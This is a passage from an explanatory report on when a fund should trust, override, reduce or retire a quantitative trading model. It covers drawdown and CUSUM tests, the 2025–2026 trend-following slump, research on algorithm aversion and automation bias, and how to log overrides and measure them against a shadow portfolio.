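The limit has to loosen as the record gets longer. A firm that fixed it at 15.7 percent would stop one in ten models with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 in the first year, but more than half of them within five years. LeCompte reports in *Maximum Drawdown as Portfolio/Strategy Performance Metric* that Van Hemert and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations for each set of assumptions and also found it useful to change the limit over time.

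Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, give a shortcut for judging the drawdown a model is in at the end of ten years. If the model's Sharpe ratio is *S*, there is a 5 percent chance that the drawdown is deeper than 1.50/*S* times the annual volatility, and a 5 percent chance that it has lasted longer than 2.14/*S*² years. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and a volatility of 10 percent, those limits are about 21 percent and 4.4 years. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the drawdown has a 5 percent chance of lasting seven years or more.

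A drawdown beyond the limit can mean that the model was unlucky, that the firm overestimated its Sharpe ratio, or that real returns produce deeper drawdowns than the simulation allows. The test can't separate bad luck from an overestimate. Rej and colleagues suggest lowering the assumed Sharpe ratio until the observed drawdown is just within the limit. A 30 percent drawdown at 10 percent volatility would lower the assumed ratio to 0.5. This is a cautious upper bound rather than a best estimate, because a drawdown that deep would still have only a one-in-twenty chance of occurring at 0.5.

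The simulation should also match the strategy. Landolfi found that for strategies with many small gains and rare large losses, the one-in-ten worst drawdown was about a third deeper than the normal distribution predicts. For trend-following strategies, drawdown depth hardly changed, but recoveries took about 8 to 10 percent longer. Uncertainty about the Sharpe ratio mattered more than most of these style differences. When Landolfi allowed for the error in a ratio estimated from three years of data, the one-in-ten loss below the starting value grew by 48 percent.

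Managers also tend to expect a recovery too soon. Bailey and López de Prado, in *Stop-outs under serial correlation and the triple penance rule*, show that under standard assumptions a fund should allow three times as long for the recovery as for the fall. If a working model has a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and 10 percent volatility, the loss since launch that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding at any given time peaks at about 9.7 percent after 1.4 years and doesn't return to zero until 5.5 years after launch. But when they dropped the assumption that returns are independent, the ratio of recovery time to fall time was as low as 1.6 for the hedge fund indexes they studied, according to CAIA, a professional body for investors in hedge funds and similar assets.

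### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used a chart called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment. Thomas Philips, Emmanuel Yashchin and David Stein adapted it to monitor investment managers in 2003. The chart adds up evidence as it arrives and raises an alarm when there is enough, rather than waiting for a fixed date.

For the model in the example, a working version earns 7 percent a year above cash and a worthless one earns nothing. The chart compares each return with the halfway point, 3.5 percent a year, and keeps a running total of the shortfall:

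*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *k* − *r*ₜ)

Here *C*ₜ is the total after period *t*, *r*ₜ is the return above cash and *k* is the halfway point for one period. If the model is worthless, the total rises by 3.5 points a year on average. If it works, good returns keep pushing the total back towards zero. The total can't go below zero, so good years can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

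In this hypothetical series of half-years, *k* is 1.75 percent. The returns are simply added up, without compounding.

| Half-year | Return above cash | Drawdown | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | −4% | 4% | 5.75% |
| 3 | −7% | 11% | 14.5% |
| 4 | +3% | 8% | 13.25% |
| 5 | −8% | 16% | 23% |
| 6 | +5% | 11% | 19.75% |
| 7 | −9% | 20% | 30.5% |

An alarm set at 20 percent would go off in the fifth half-year, and one set at 30 percent in the seventh. At the end, the drawdown is still just within the 21 percent limit.

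A lower alarm level gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. The next table is based on a standard approximation and is for a chart that the firm updates every month. Updating it twice a year, as in the example, would delay both true and false alarms.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm if the model works | Average time to an alarm if it is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 years | 1.3 years |
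| 20% | 10 years | 3.4 years |
| 30% | 29 years | 5.8 years |
| 43% | 86 years | 9.3 years |

The bottom row uses a formula from Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025), which sets the alarm level at −ln(*a*) divided by the gap between the good and bad ratios, where *a* is the tolerance for false alarms. With a tolerance of 5 percent and a gap of 0.7, the alarm level is 4.28 times annual volatility. This makes the chart very slow to raise an alarm, even though the tolerance sounds like that of an ordinary 5 percent test.

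CUSUM is only slightly faster than a drawdown limit here. By the same approximation, a 21 percent drawdown limit produces a false alarm every 28 years on average and detects a worthless model after 6.1 years. Both methods improve on the 12.6-year test mainly because they monitor returns continuously and disregard old gains.

Uthaisaad's *cusumActMgr* (2022), the documentation for a program based on the 2003 method, describes a CUSUM chart for detecting a fall in the information ratio from 0.5 to 0. On average, the chart takes 41 months to detect the fall and gives a false alarm every 84 months, so a firm that ran it on ten sound models would get about 1.4 false alarms a year. The documentation compares the 41 months with the 16 years a traditional test would need to reach a t-statistic of 2. This comparison makes CUSUM look better than it should, because a t-statistic of 2 is a much stricter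 standard of proof.

Morgan Stanley Investment Management tested CUSUM on stock funds that had previously done better than most, using data from 1993 to 2020. Firing the manager every time the chart raised an alarm would have been right in 52.8 percent of cases, in which the fund failed to recover over the next three years. The firm then compared each fund with others of a similar style. It recommended keeping a manager who had beaten those peers, if the peers had a good long-term record but had recently lagged the wider market. Of the managers who passed all three checks, 62.1 percent recovered. By the firm's own figures, the full method was right in 59.5 percent of cases. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, though even a careful investigation of returns leaves a lot of doubt.

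### Evidence that arrives sooner than returns

A manager who looks only at returns misses the most useful evidence of whether a model is broken. If a data supplier changes its definition of profit, for example, the model's inputs will jump on the day of the change. The firm can rerun the old forecasts with a saved copy of the data and find the problem within a day.

Trading costs are also much easier to measure than returns. Suppose the model trades ten times its capital each year, and the cost per dollar traded rises from 0.2 to 0.4 percent. Its annual return falls by 2 percentage points, which lowers its Sharpe ratio from 0.7 to 0.5. Detecting that change from returns alone would take about 155 years. But if the fund makes 2,000 independent trades a month and the cost of each varies by about 1 percentage point, the average cost for a single month is accurate to about 0.02 percentage points.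 Rej and colleagues recommend monitoring a strategy's returns both before and after costs. If returns before costs have held up, the firm should trade more slowly or manage less money instead of replacing the forecasts.

A manager can detect a broken model sooner by checking its forecasts than by watching the portfolio's returns, because limits on short selling and trading add noise to those returns. In the earlier example of a model with an information coefficient of 0.03, a breadth of 1,000 and a transfer coefficient of 0.6, it would take about 19 years of portfolio returns to show that the model had lost its skill. Comparing every forecast directly with its outcome would take about seven.

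The firm can also test each part of the signal. If forecasts based on analysts' estimates have stopped working while those based on price trends still do, it can reduce the weight on the estimates and keep the rest. But the more parts it tests, the more false alarms it will get. Actuarial Post's *Judging Fund Manager Performance* notes that if a firm tests 20 sound fund managers at the 5 percent level, one is likely to fail.

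**Crowding** can cause a sound model to fail. Campbell Harvey, writing for the investment firm Research Affiliates, describes a model that correctly finds a mispricing but fails in live trading because other investors have found it too. The signs include higher fees for borrowing the shares the model shorts, returns that move more closely with similar funds' returns, and prices that move against the fund before it can finish an order. A smaller allocation may still be profitable.

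An overfitted model never worked. If researchers try 100 unrelated, worthless rules on ten years of data, the best one will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 on average. An overfitted model tends to disappoint from its first day of live trading, whereas a model that breaks has usually done well for a while. The strongest evidence of overfitting is in the firm's research records, which should show how many rules the researchers tried before choosing this one. If the number is large, the firm should lower the Sharpe ratio it uses in its drawdown and CUSUM tests.

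Sometimes the reason a strategy worked disappears suddenly. Suppose a fund buys bonds that insurers have to sell when a rating agency downgrades them. If regulators adopt a rule that lets insurers keep those bonds, the forced sales stop. The fund should retire the model when the rule takes effect, even if the model has just had its best year. A manager can do this only if someone wrote down why the strategy was supposed to make money.

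### Trend-following funds in 2025

Trend-following funds buy whatever has been rising and short whatever has been falling, mostly using futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. They lose money when prices keep reversing, as happened in early 2025. Man Group's AHL Diversified Programme lost 7.8 percent in nine days of April, which left it down 15.15 percent for the year, according to Hedgeweek's *Man Group's quant hedge funds slide as market volatility roils trend strategies*. Mackenzie (2025), in *Hedge funds struggle as macro funds embrace markets*, cited Société Générale in putting the average loss for such funds at more than 11 percent by the end of May. By the end of June, managed futures funds, most of which follow trends, were heading for their worst year since at least 1998.

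The SG Trend Index, which tracks ten of the largest trend-following funds, fell 20.4 percent between May 2024 and May 2025. That was its second-largest drawdown since it began in 2000, according to *Does Trend-Following's Recent Struggle Signal That the Strategy Is Structurally Broken?* by the investment consultancy Cambridge Associates. The consultancy concluded that the strategy was not broken, noting that the index had been through 16 drawdowns of more than 10 percent since 2000 and that most had led to strong recoveries.

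That record is reassuring about trend following in general but less so about any one model. Société Générale reselects the index's members every January, so a fund that shrinks enough drops out, and the index can recover even if that fund never does. Past recoveries also don't rule out that a strategy has now stopped working for good.

A manager could have run the drawdown test in May 2025, when the index had fallen by about 24 percent measured against cash. Its record implies an annual volatility of about 12 percent, so the fall was twice its volatility. The index has had a Sharpe ratio of 0.50 since 2020, according to Aussie Turtles' *Battle of the Trend Following Indexes* (2026). In Landolfi's simulations, the one-in-ten limit for that ratio is 2.45 times volatility after three years and 2.96 times after five, so the drawdown was within both limits. The later recovery raised the Sharpe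 ratio, but a lower ratio would have made the drawdown look even more ordinary.

The CUSUM chart in *cusumActMgr* would probably have raised an alarm, because its default alarm threshold is about 23 percent for a fund this volatile and the index's shortfall had reached about 27 percent. The two tests differ because the default chart allows a false alarm every seven years.

Neither result would have justified a confident conclusion. A manager might have started with a 10 percent estimate of the chance that trend following had stopped working, meaning that its Sharpe ratio had fallen to zero. The losses would have raised that estimate to about 25 percent, even when measured from the peak, which makes them look as bad as possible. Many firms lost money at the same time, so a coding error at one of them was an unlikely explanation. Sharp reversals around the April tariff announcements explained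 much of the losses, but a manager couldn't know whether such reversals would become normal.

Prices then began to trend again. Managed futures funds gained 7.5 percent in the six months to November. The research firm PivotalPath attributed the gain to more persistent trends in interest rates, currencies and commodities, Connect Money reports. The SG Trend Index finished 2025 up 2.39 percent, according to Top Traders Unplugged's *Trend Following Performance Report*.

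The recovery continued in 2026, though not smoothly. In March, after the Iran war began, trend-following funds had their worst stretch in almost a year, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Says Hedge Funds Hit by Worst Drawdown Since April* (2026). Mackenzie and Cooper, in *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, reported that funds that trade market trends by algorithm lost a quarter of their gains for the year in just over two weeks in early summer. Even so, PivotalPath's managed futures index was up 14.34 percent by the end of September, its fourth-best result for that period in 29 years, according to Institutional Investor's *Systematic Hedge Funds Deliver Near-Record Returns in September*. Brennan (2026), in *THIS WEEK IN TREND*, estimated that as of November 27 the SG Trend Index was down 2.85 percent for the month but up 11.15 percent for the year.

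A fund that stopped trend following in May 2025 missed a gain of about 32 percent by the end of October 2026. That doesn't prove the strategy is sound, because the calculation that raised the manager's doubt to 25 percent would lower it only to about 13 percent after this gain. An investor who bought at the peak in May 2024 had made only about 5 percent by October 2026, less than cash earned.

### Keeping, reducing or retiring the model

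A manager can trust a model partially and size its allocation to match. The best size for a position rises in proportion to its expected return, as in the optimiser's formula for the pump maker. If a model earns nothing above cash once it is broken, its expected return is proportional to the chance that it still works. A manager whose confidence falls from 90 to 75 percent should therefore cut the allocation by about a sixth. That is a much smaller cut than most people would want after a 20 percent drawdown, and it may not be worth the trading costs.

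Keeping the full allocation makes sense when the drawdown is within the simulated range and the firm has found nothing wrong with the data, costs or forecasts. Cambridge Associates goes further and advises investors to add money during bad periods and trim after good ones. Topping up a holding that has shrunk below its target size is reasonable if confidence in the strategy hasn't changed, but raising the target because of the losses means forecasting that the strategy will rebound.

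When a model's losses are unusual but unexplained, the firm can reduce its allocation in steps. It might investigate when the CUSUM reaches 20 percent, cut the allocation by a quarter at 30 percent and cut it again if the forecasts have also weakened. As with cuts during a market shock, the firm should decide in advance on these steps and the evidence that would reverse them. Van Hemert and colleagues note that using drawdown rules to reduce risk also affects expected returns.

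Whether to retire a model depends on what would replace it. If the money could earn 4 percent a year above cash elsewhere at similar risk, a model that earns 7 percent above cash when it works and only the cash return when it doesn't is worth keeping as long as the chance that it still works is above 4/7, or about 57 percent. Returns will rarely show quickly whether the chance is that high, so most sound decisions to retire a model will rest on a known cause, such as a rule change or an overfitted backtest.

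### Rewriting a model after losses

In spring 2025, Man Group called 150 quantitative staff back to the office full-time for a confidential project to adapt its models and trading, according to Hedgeweek's *Trend following hedge funds suffer worst start to year since 1998*. By December, researchers elsewhere had proposed ways to make trend following less vulnerable to reversals, according to Mannix (2025), *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*. Man Group's changes are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much of its later recovery came from them and how much from the return of trends.

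Such work can be ordinary research or an unacknowledged override. Suppose a model uses the past 12 months of prices to decide what to buy, and has just lost money in a reversal. A manager who sold its positions by hand would have to justify an override. If the manager instead asks researchers to shorten the period to three months, the model sells many of the same positions itself. The fund still follows a rule, but someone changed it because they disliked what it was doing.

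The new version will also look better than it is. Suppose researchers try 20 variants that are all equally good, each with a volatility of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.8 with the others. In any one year, the best variant will beat the average by about 8 percentage points through luck alone. If the researchers choose the variant that did best in the year of the losses, they will seem to have solved the problem when they look at its backtest. Landolfi, citing earlier work on trend following, warns that there is rarely enough data to support more elaborate models without a serious risk of overfitting.

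A change that would have helped in the last bad period can hurt in the next one. In November 2026, share indexes fell by 8.47 percent on average in one week and rose by 5.22 percent the next. Brennan suggests that systems relying on shorter periods may have followed the fall and then lost money in the rebound, though this can't be confirmed without data on their positions.

A useful check on a change to the model is whether the firm would have made it if the model had been making money. Fixes for data errors, adjustments for higher trading costs, and projects already on the research list before the losses pass easily. For anything else, researchers should write down the reason for the change before testing it, and leave the losing period out of the data they use to choose the new settings. The revised model should then go through the same approval as a new one and start with a small allocation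 while the old version continues to run.

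## Why managers intervene at the wrong times

A manager who knows when an override is justified can still override the model at the wrong time. Some managers overrule a model that forecasts better than they do, often soon after it has lost money. Others get used to a model that is usually right and let a faulty order through. The same manager can check too little in a good year and then change too much in a bad one.

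### Abandoning a better model after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) traced much of people's reluctance to rely on a model to seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and predicted how successful real students had been. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups: one practised on 15 students and saw the results, one saw the model's results for 15 students, one did both and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10.

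People's errors were 15 to 29 percent larger than the model's on this task, and 90 to 97 percent larger in two experiments about air traffic. Across all five experiments, 83 percent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better. Yet people who saw both sets were among the least likely to choose the model, and even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had never seen its results. In one of the four experiments that allowed this last comparison, the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

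Seeing the model's mistakes lowered people's confidence in it in all four of those experiments, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered their confidence in the person in only one. Most people who trusted the two equally still chose the human.

A fund's model gives its manager many more mistakes to look at, because even a good stock model is wrong almost half the time.

Some research has found the opposite of aversion. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) concluded that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment. This conflicts less than it seems to with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings, because most of their participants also chose the model when they knew nothing about its performance. Experiments that offer a choice between a human fund manager and an algorithm have had mixed results. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes in its literature review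 that aversion is often stronger among experts, and *Casting out the devil with beelzebub* (2024) reports that people became less willing to use a superior algorithm when they could lose money. A portfolio manager is an expert who has often seen the model lose money, so it is reasonable to expect aversion.

### Reacting to last month's losses

Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, followed 4,374 lenders on a large Chinese online lending platform. The lenders could choose loans themselves or let a program choose for them, and could switch between the two at any time. They used the program less after a month in which more of its loans had defaulted. Neither defaults from the month before that nor the program's rate of return had a detectable effect.

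Lenders whose use of the program fluctuated the most earned lower returns, whether they mostly increased or mostly decreased their use. The result held when Ge and colleagues compared lenders with similar investments and experience. These lenders may still have been worse investors in other ways, so the fluctuations may not have caused the whole difference.

Some professional managers also trade more during losing streaks. *Holding the Line* (Woodcock, Pejić and de Nadai, 2018) examined 250,000 trades in 29 actively managed stock portfolios at 21 firms, defining a losing streak as at least five losing days in a row. About 35 percent of the managers changed how much they traded during these streaks, and all those who did traded more, by 88 percent on average.

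Those who traded more also traded worse. The share of their trades that made money barely changed, from 51 to 52 percent, but their average gain on a winning trade fell from 110 percent of the average loss on a losing one to 61 percent. At those rates, the average trade goes from a small profit to a loss.

Woodcock and colleagues put the cost at 0.35 percent of the portfolio a year, which is probably too high. They multiplied a loss of 0.023 percent per streak, winning or losing, by 16 streaks a year. But if daily results are random, a manager should have only about eight separate streaks a year. They seem to have counted every day on which a streak had reached five days or more. With eight streaks, the cost is about 0.18 percent. The group that traded more had only about ten managers, and the researchers worked for Essentia Analytics, which sells this kind of analysis. The managers were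 changing their own portfolios rather than overriding a model, but a manager who can override a model probably feels the same urge to act.

This habit would appear in an override log as a cluster of overrides after losses. If a manager makes 24 unrelated overrides in a year and losses don't influence their timing, about five should come just after the worst fifth of weeks. The chance of 12 or more is about 1 in 1,000. Bad weeks also bring more news that the model's data leave out, so the firm should read the reasons for the overrides before blaming the manager. A cluster is fine if thereasons are takeover bids and data errors, but it is a warning sign if the notes say that the model "isn't working".

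The obvious remedy is a waiting period, such as a month, before anyone cuts a model's allocation or changes its settings because of recent results. The lenders studied by Ge and colleagues reacted only to the latest month, which suggests, though only indirectly because nobody made them wait, that the urge to intervene may fade. The delay shouldn't apply to wrong inputs, illegal trades or a real threat of forced sales. It is also poorly suited to single trades, because the order will have gone through or become outdated by the time the wait ends.

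### Allowing small changes

Banning all overrides can backfire if the manager then loses faith in the model and pushes the firm to drop it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether a little control makes people more willing to use an imperfect model. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a maths test. They knew the model's predictions were off by 17.5 points on average, and most had to choose between using the model and relying on themselves.

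| Changes allowed to the model's predictions | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (288 people)** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% |
| Up to 10 points on each prediction | 76% |
| **Second experiment (816 people)** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 points on each prediction | 71% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |

Letting people change the model's forecasts by up to 2 points worked almost as well as letting them change them by up to 10. In a third experiment, people who chose to make changes of up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who chose to make unlimited changes and 24.5 for those who chose to use only their own forecasts. The people who chose capped changes may have differed from the rest, so it is fairer to compare participants by which option the researchers offered them.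 Those offered capped changes also did better than those offered unlimited ones.

Later studies support the main finding. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people predicted bicycle rentals. When participants could change the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes, 73.9 percent chose to use it, compared with 51.1 percent when they couldn't change them. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also reports less aversion when people could alter the results by just a few percent.

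The advantage of a cap is less certain. In Bohlen and colleagues' study, people who could change predictions freely had slightly smaller errors than those with the 50-bike limit, though the difference could have been due to chance. Charts of how the model worked had little effect on whether people chose it. But explanations can help people choose when to disagree with a model, as in the loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu.

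Letting a manager make small changes to the model's forecasts can help a fund by keeping the manager from abandoning the model, but it doesn't make the forecasts better. In the first round of the third experiment, people who had to follow the model exactly made smaller errors than those who could change its forecasts freely, and did about as well as those who could make only small changes. A firm might accept a few slightly worse forecasts if its manager is close to switching the model off, but it has little reason to do so if the manager already follows the model calmly.

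Involving managers earlier is another way to give them some control. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting forecasters help choose a model and its settings can reduce the number of changes they make later. People are often good at avoiding the worst model, even if they don't always pick the best one.

### Accepting a faulty order

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a computer's bad advice. For example, the manager sees that the pump maker has split its shares but still approves the large purchase, assuming the model has allowed for the split. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the computer gave no warning, as when the manager never looks at the order because the checking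 software didn't flag it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and people who thought well of AI also corrected fewer. If a trading screen lets a manager approve an order with one click but requires a form and a phone call to question it, more faulty orders will go through.

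Experts can be misled too. Dermatologists became less accurate when researchers showed them a wrong answer from an AI system, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, found clear automation bias in about 7 percent of cases. Time pressure seemed to make these errors more severe. It didn't make them more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a change.

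Many laboratory studies probably overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Several of the nine tested online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the other studies that did the same. Fund managers have both expertise and a stake in the result, but they also review long lists of mostly sound orders, and few of these experiments reproduce that condition.

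The best evidence on automation bias in finance is ambiguous. The German bankers in Yang and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed with the neural network, but agreeing with a model that is usually right isn't a mistake in itself. To detect the bias, researchers have to look at what people do when the model is wrong.

### Losing attention and skill

A good model gives its manager little practice at catching errors. Suppose one order in 1,000 is faulty, and the checking software flags 90 percent of faulty orders and 2 percent of sound ones. Out of 10,000 orders, it will flag 9 of the 10 faulty ones and about 200 sound ones. About 22 of every 23 warnings will be false, and the manager may start to dismiss them without looking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI programs that check software for security flaws, reviews research on people and notes that false alarms often lead them to ignore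 a warning system.

Managers' skill may also fade, because a manager who never works out what an order should look like has less to compare it with. Much of the argument is common sense rather than evidence from funds, though *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood the material well but learned the least.

A log with no overrides can be a sign that reviewers aren't properly checking the model's orders, but it could also mean that nothing went wrong. To find out which, the firm should compare the log with errors that came to light later, such as corrections from its data supplier. If the supplier corrected 12 profit figures that had affected large orders, and nobody had questioned any of those orders, the reviewers weren't checking them properly.

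One remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before seeing the model's output. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on bad advice when they have to decide first. But this could make algorithm aversion worse. In the first experiment on adjustable models, people's predictions differed from the model's by an average of 8.2 points when they saw the model's first, and by 18.7 points when they didn't see them. The model was the better forecaster, so staying close to it made people's predictions more accurate.

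A fund can avoid some of this conflict by asking the reviewer to predict the model's order instead of the stock's return, so the reviewer has no rival forecast to defend. For the largest orders, the reviewer would look at changes in the inputs and write down whether the model should buy or sell, and roughly how much. If the pump maker's only news is a share split, the reviewer should expect almost no trade, and a large purchase would stand out.

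Better warnings may also help. *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* examines a program that gave employees optional advice on their workplace savings. When it alerted savers that their portfolios had drifted too far from their targets, they moved closer to the targets and earned higher returns. These savers had probably been paying little attention before, and each alert concerned a real gap that was easy to check.

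A firm can also test its reviewers by planting known errors in a copy of the trading list that can't reach the market. Ten errors are enough for a rough test, because a reviewer who misses 30 percent of errors has only a 3 percent chance of catching all ten. The test also gives reviewers practice, though it is unclear how much of the benefit would last.

### What clients and employers punish

A manager may intervene at the wrong time because it is the safest thing for his or her career. Suppose that following the model when it is wrong costs the fund as much as overriding it when it is right. An override then helps the fund if the chance that the model is wrong is above one-half. But the manager also considers the blame for each mistake. If *F* is the blame for following a failing model and *V* is the blame for a mistaken override, overriding is safer for the manager when:

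Chance that the model is wrong > *V* / (*V* + *F*)

If clients blame the manager twice as much for following a failing model as for a mistaken override, the threshold for overriding falls to one-third, and the manager will override too often. If they blame a mistaken override twice as much, the threshold rises to two-thirds, and the manager will fail to stop some bad orders.

A manager could plausibly be blamed either for following the model or for overriding it. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for taking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Harvey and colleagues say that some large investors avoid systematic funds altogether. A manager with clients like these has a reason to be seen intervening. But at a firm that has promised clients not to interfere with its model, a failed override would be much harder to explain than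 a bad month.

Caution can also hurt a manager's career. CIO's *Why Cautious Managers Have Short Careers* describes a study in which 36 percent of the managers most averse to losses were likely to lose their jobs, compared with 5.9 percent of the least averse. The cautious managers' funds also earned 1.16 to 2.11 percent less a year after adjusting for risk. This suggests that employers punish caution when it lowers returns. However, the two groups ran different kinds of fund, and the study didn't examine overrides.

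The pressure to act depends on how often clients check results. CFA Institute, citing the investment strategist Joachim Klement, gives the example of a skilled manager with a true information ratio of 0.5, who will still lag the benchmark in 31 percent of years, 40 percent of quarters and 44 percent of months. Clients who get monthly reports will therefore see about five disappointing months in a normal year. If managers override to avoid blame, overrides should cluster before client meetings and at the ends of quarters, even when nothing has happened to the model or the market.

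Money Management, a trade publication, reports that the investor Jeremy Grantham has long warned about decisions managers make for fear of upsetting clients and losing their jobs. Clients could reduce that fear by agreeing on a longer review period before losses begin, and they could ask better questions afterwards. CFA Institute points out that standard questionnaires rarely include a question about what the firm learned about its model from a specific failure. Managers can therefore present changed settings as learning, which rewards the kind of rewriting after losses that can make a model worse.

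Blame can also affect which trades a manager blocks. Vetoing purchases of troubled companies is safe for the manager because clients can see a failing company in the fund's holdings but not a winner the manager refused to buy. Yet Greenblatt's clients missed many winners by avoiding such companies. If a model buys and sells equally often, a manager who vetoes trades at random has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of blocking purchases with 18 or more of 20 vetoes. Some imbalance is reasonable if the model favors cheap shares, because its data may not yet reflect bad news.

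Written reasons make these habits easier to challenge if the manager writes them before knowing the result. The most useful reasons probably name a fact the model lacks, as in the method from Balakrishnan and colleagues' research. A colleague can check "The company has lost its largest customer, and last year's profit doesn't include this", but can't check "Poor outlook". At the Chinese lender Chen and colleagues studied, overrides with longer notes earned more, but officers who knew more also had more to write, so the writing itself may not have helped.

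A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first one misses. If two people would each wrongly approve 30 percent of bad vetoes, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent would get past both. But if both fear the same client, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second review will add little. The reviewer should therefore see the order and the facts before hearing what the manager wants to do. There is little direct evidence on how well a second review works for overrides. *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which gives some reason to expect a benefit. But accountability can also make people too eager to override, as it did at the Chinese lender. A firm that adds a reviewer should hold the manager accountable for blocking sound orders as well as for letting bad ones through.

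## How a firm can measure whether its overrides help

To measure whether its overrides help, a firm needs a log of what the manager changed and why. It also needs a shadow portfolio that follows the model without overrides, so it can compare the fund's results with the model's. In 2008, firms starting to combine models with judgment told Fabozzi and colleagues that they planned to work out who or what was adding value. Some countries require banks to do something similar. For example, a Central Bank of Bahrain rule (2008) requires banks to track separately how loans perform when a person has overridden the model's credit rating.

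### Writing the log

The manager should fill in the log before the override takes effect, in a system that doesn't allow later edits. An entry for the pump maker might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 9:10 a.m. |
| Model's order | Buy $3 million of shares |
| Override | Veto the whole order |
| Reason | The largest customer cancelled its contract yesterday, and the model's profit figure still includes it |
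| Expected effect | The shares will lag the rest of the portfolio by 4 percent |
| End date | 14 August |

The end date stops the manager from keeping a losing override open until it recovers. The expected effect lets the firm check whether the manager's estimates are usually too large. The reason has to be specific enough for the firm to group similar cases. FICO's *Model Management Best Practices*, a guide from the American credit-scoring company, advises lenders to drop vague reason codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous".

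The firm should also log corrections of wrong inputs, but in a separate category, and judge each one by whether the new figure was right. A manager who fixes a profit figure and thereby stops a purchase did the job properly even if the shares later rise.

### Running the shadow portfolio

The shadow portfolio starts with the fund's holdings and makes every trade the model recommends. It needs the same client deposits, withdrawals and legal limits as the fund, and its returns need to include realistic trading costs. If it trades ten times its capital a year and each trade costs 0.2 percent of the amount traded, leaving out those costs overstates its annual return by 2 percentage points, which may make useful overrides look harmful.

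A firm can test the simulation on months without overrides, when the fund and the shadow portfolio should earn the same return. If their returns typically differ by 0.1 percentage points a month, the firm can't reliably measure a monthly effect smaller than that.

The comparison has to cover the whole portfolio, because an override changes what the model does next. Suppose the manager vetoes the $3 million purchase and the pump maker's shares lag the rest of the portfolio by 4 percent. The veto seems to have saved $126,000, including $6,000 in trading costs. But the optimiser buys $2 million of the valve maker's shares instead. If those lag by 5 percent, they cost the fund $104,000 including trading costs, so the veto gains only $22,000.

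Overrides can also affect each other. Suppose that, on their own, selling bank shares would have saved $300,000 and cutting every position by a quarter would have saved $200,000. Together they saved $450,000, because bank shares that had already been sold could not be cut again. The firm can run the simulation with each override alone and with both, then average what each override adds when applied first and when applied second. This method credits $275,000 to the bank sale and $175,000 to the general cut.

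### Separating return from risk

To measure whether a manager timed cuts in risk well, a firm can compare the fund with a shadow portfolio scaled to the same volatility. If the firm looks only at return, any cut will seem right when prices fall and wrong when they rise. Suppose the shadow portfolio earned 10 percent above cash with a volatility of 12 percent, while the fund, whose manager cut risk several times, earned 7 percent above cash with a volatility of 8 percent. The overrides lowered the return by 3 points. Scaled down to 8 percent volatility, the shadow portfolio would have earned only about 6.7 percent, so taking less risk lowered the return by about 3.3 points and the timing of the cuts added about 0.3.

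In *Performance Attribution*, Hsu, Kalesnik and Myers (2010) proposed a similar split for factors, separating the value of a manager's constant exposure to a factor from the value of changing that exposure over time. A manager whose vetoes always leave the fund with fewer cheap shares has made a constant bet against them, which the firm could make at lower cost by changing a setting in the model.

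The firm should also use a risk model of the kind CAIA describes to separate the part of a share's return that factors explain from the part specific to the company. If the pump maker lagged by 4 percentage points and its exposure to industrial shares explains 3 of them, only the remaining point supports a veto based on a lost customer.

To measure the effect of cuts that prevent forced sales, a firm needs to make another adjustment, because no lender can demand money from a shadow portfolio. The simulation should include forced sales whenever the shadow portfolio's losses would have triggered them.

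### A quarter with five overrides

Suppose a manager vetoes five purchases of $3 million each in one quarter. The firm measures the result of each veto over the period recorded in the log, accounting for costs and any changes to later trades.

| Company | Reason in the log | Expected gain | Actual gain | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket chain | Auditor resigned yesterday | 10% | +15% | +$450,000 |
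| Bank | Borrowers may default | 3% | −2% | −$60,000 |
| Airline | Fuel may get dearer | 2% | +1% | +$30,000 |
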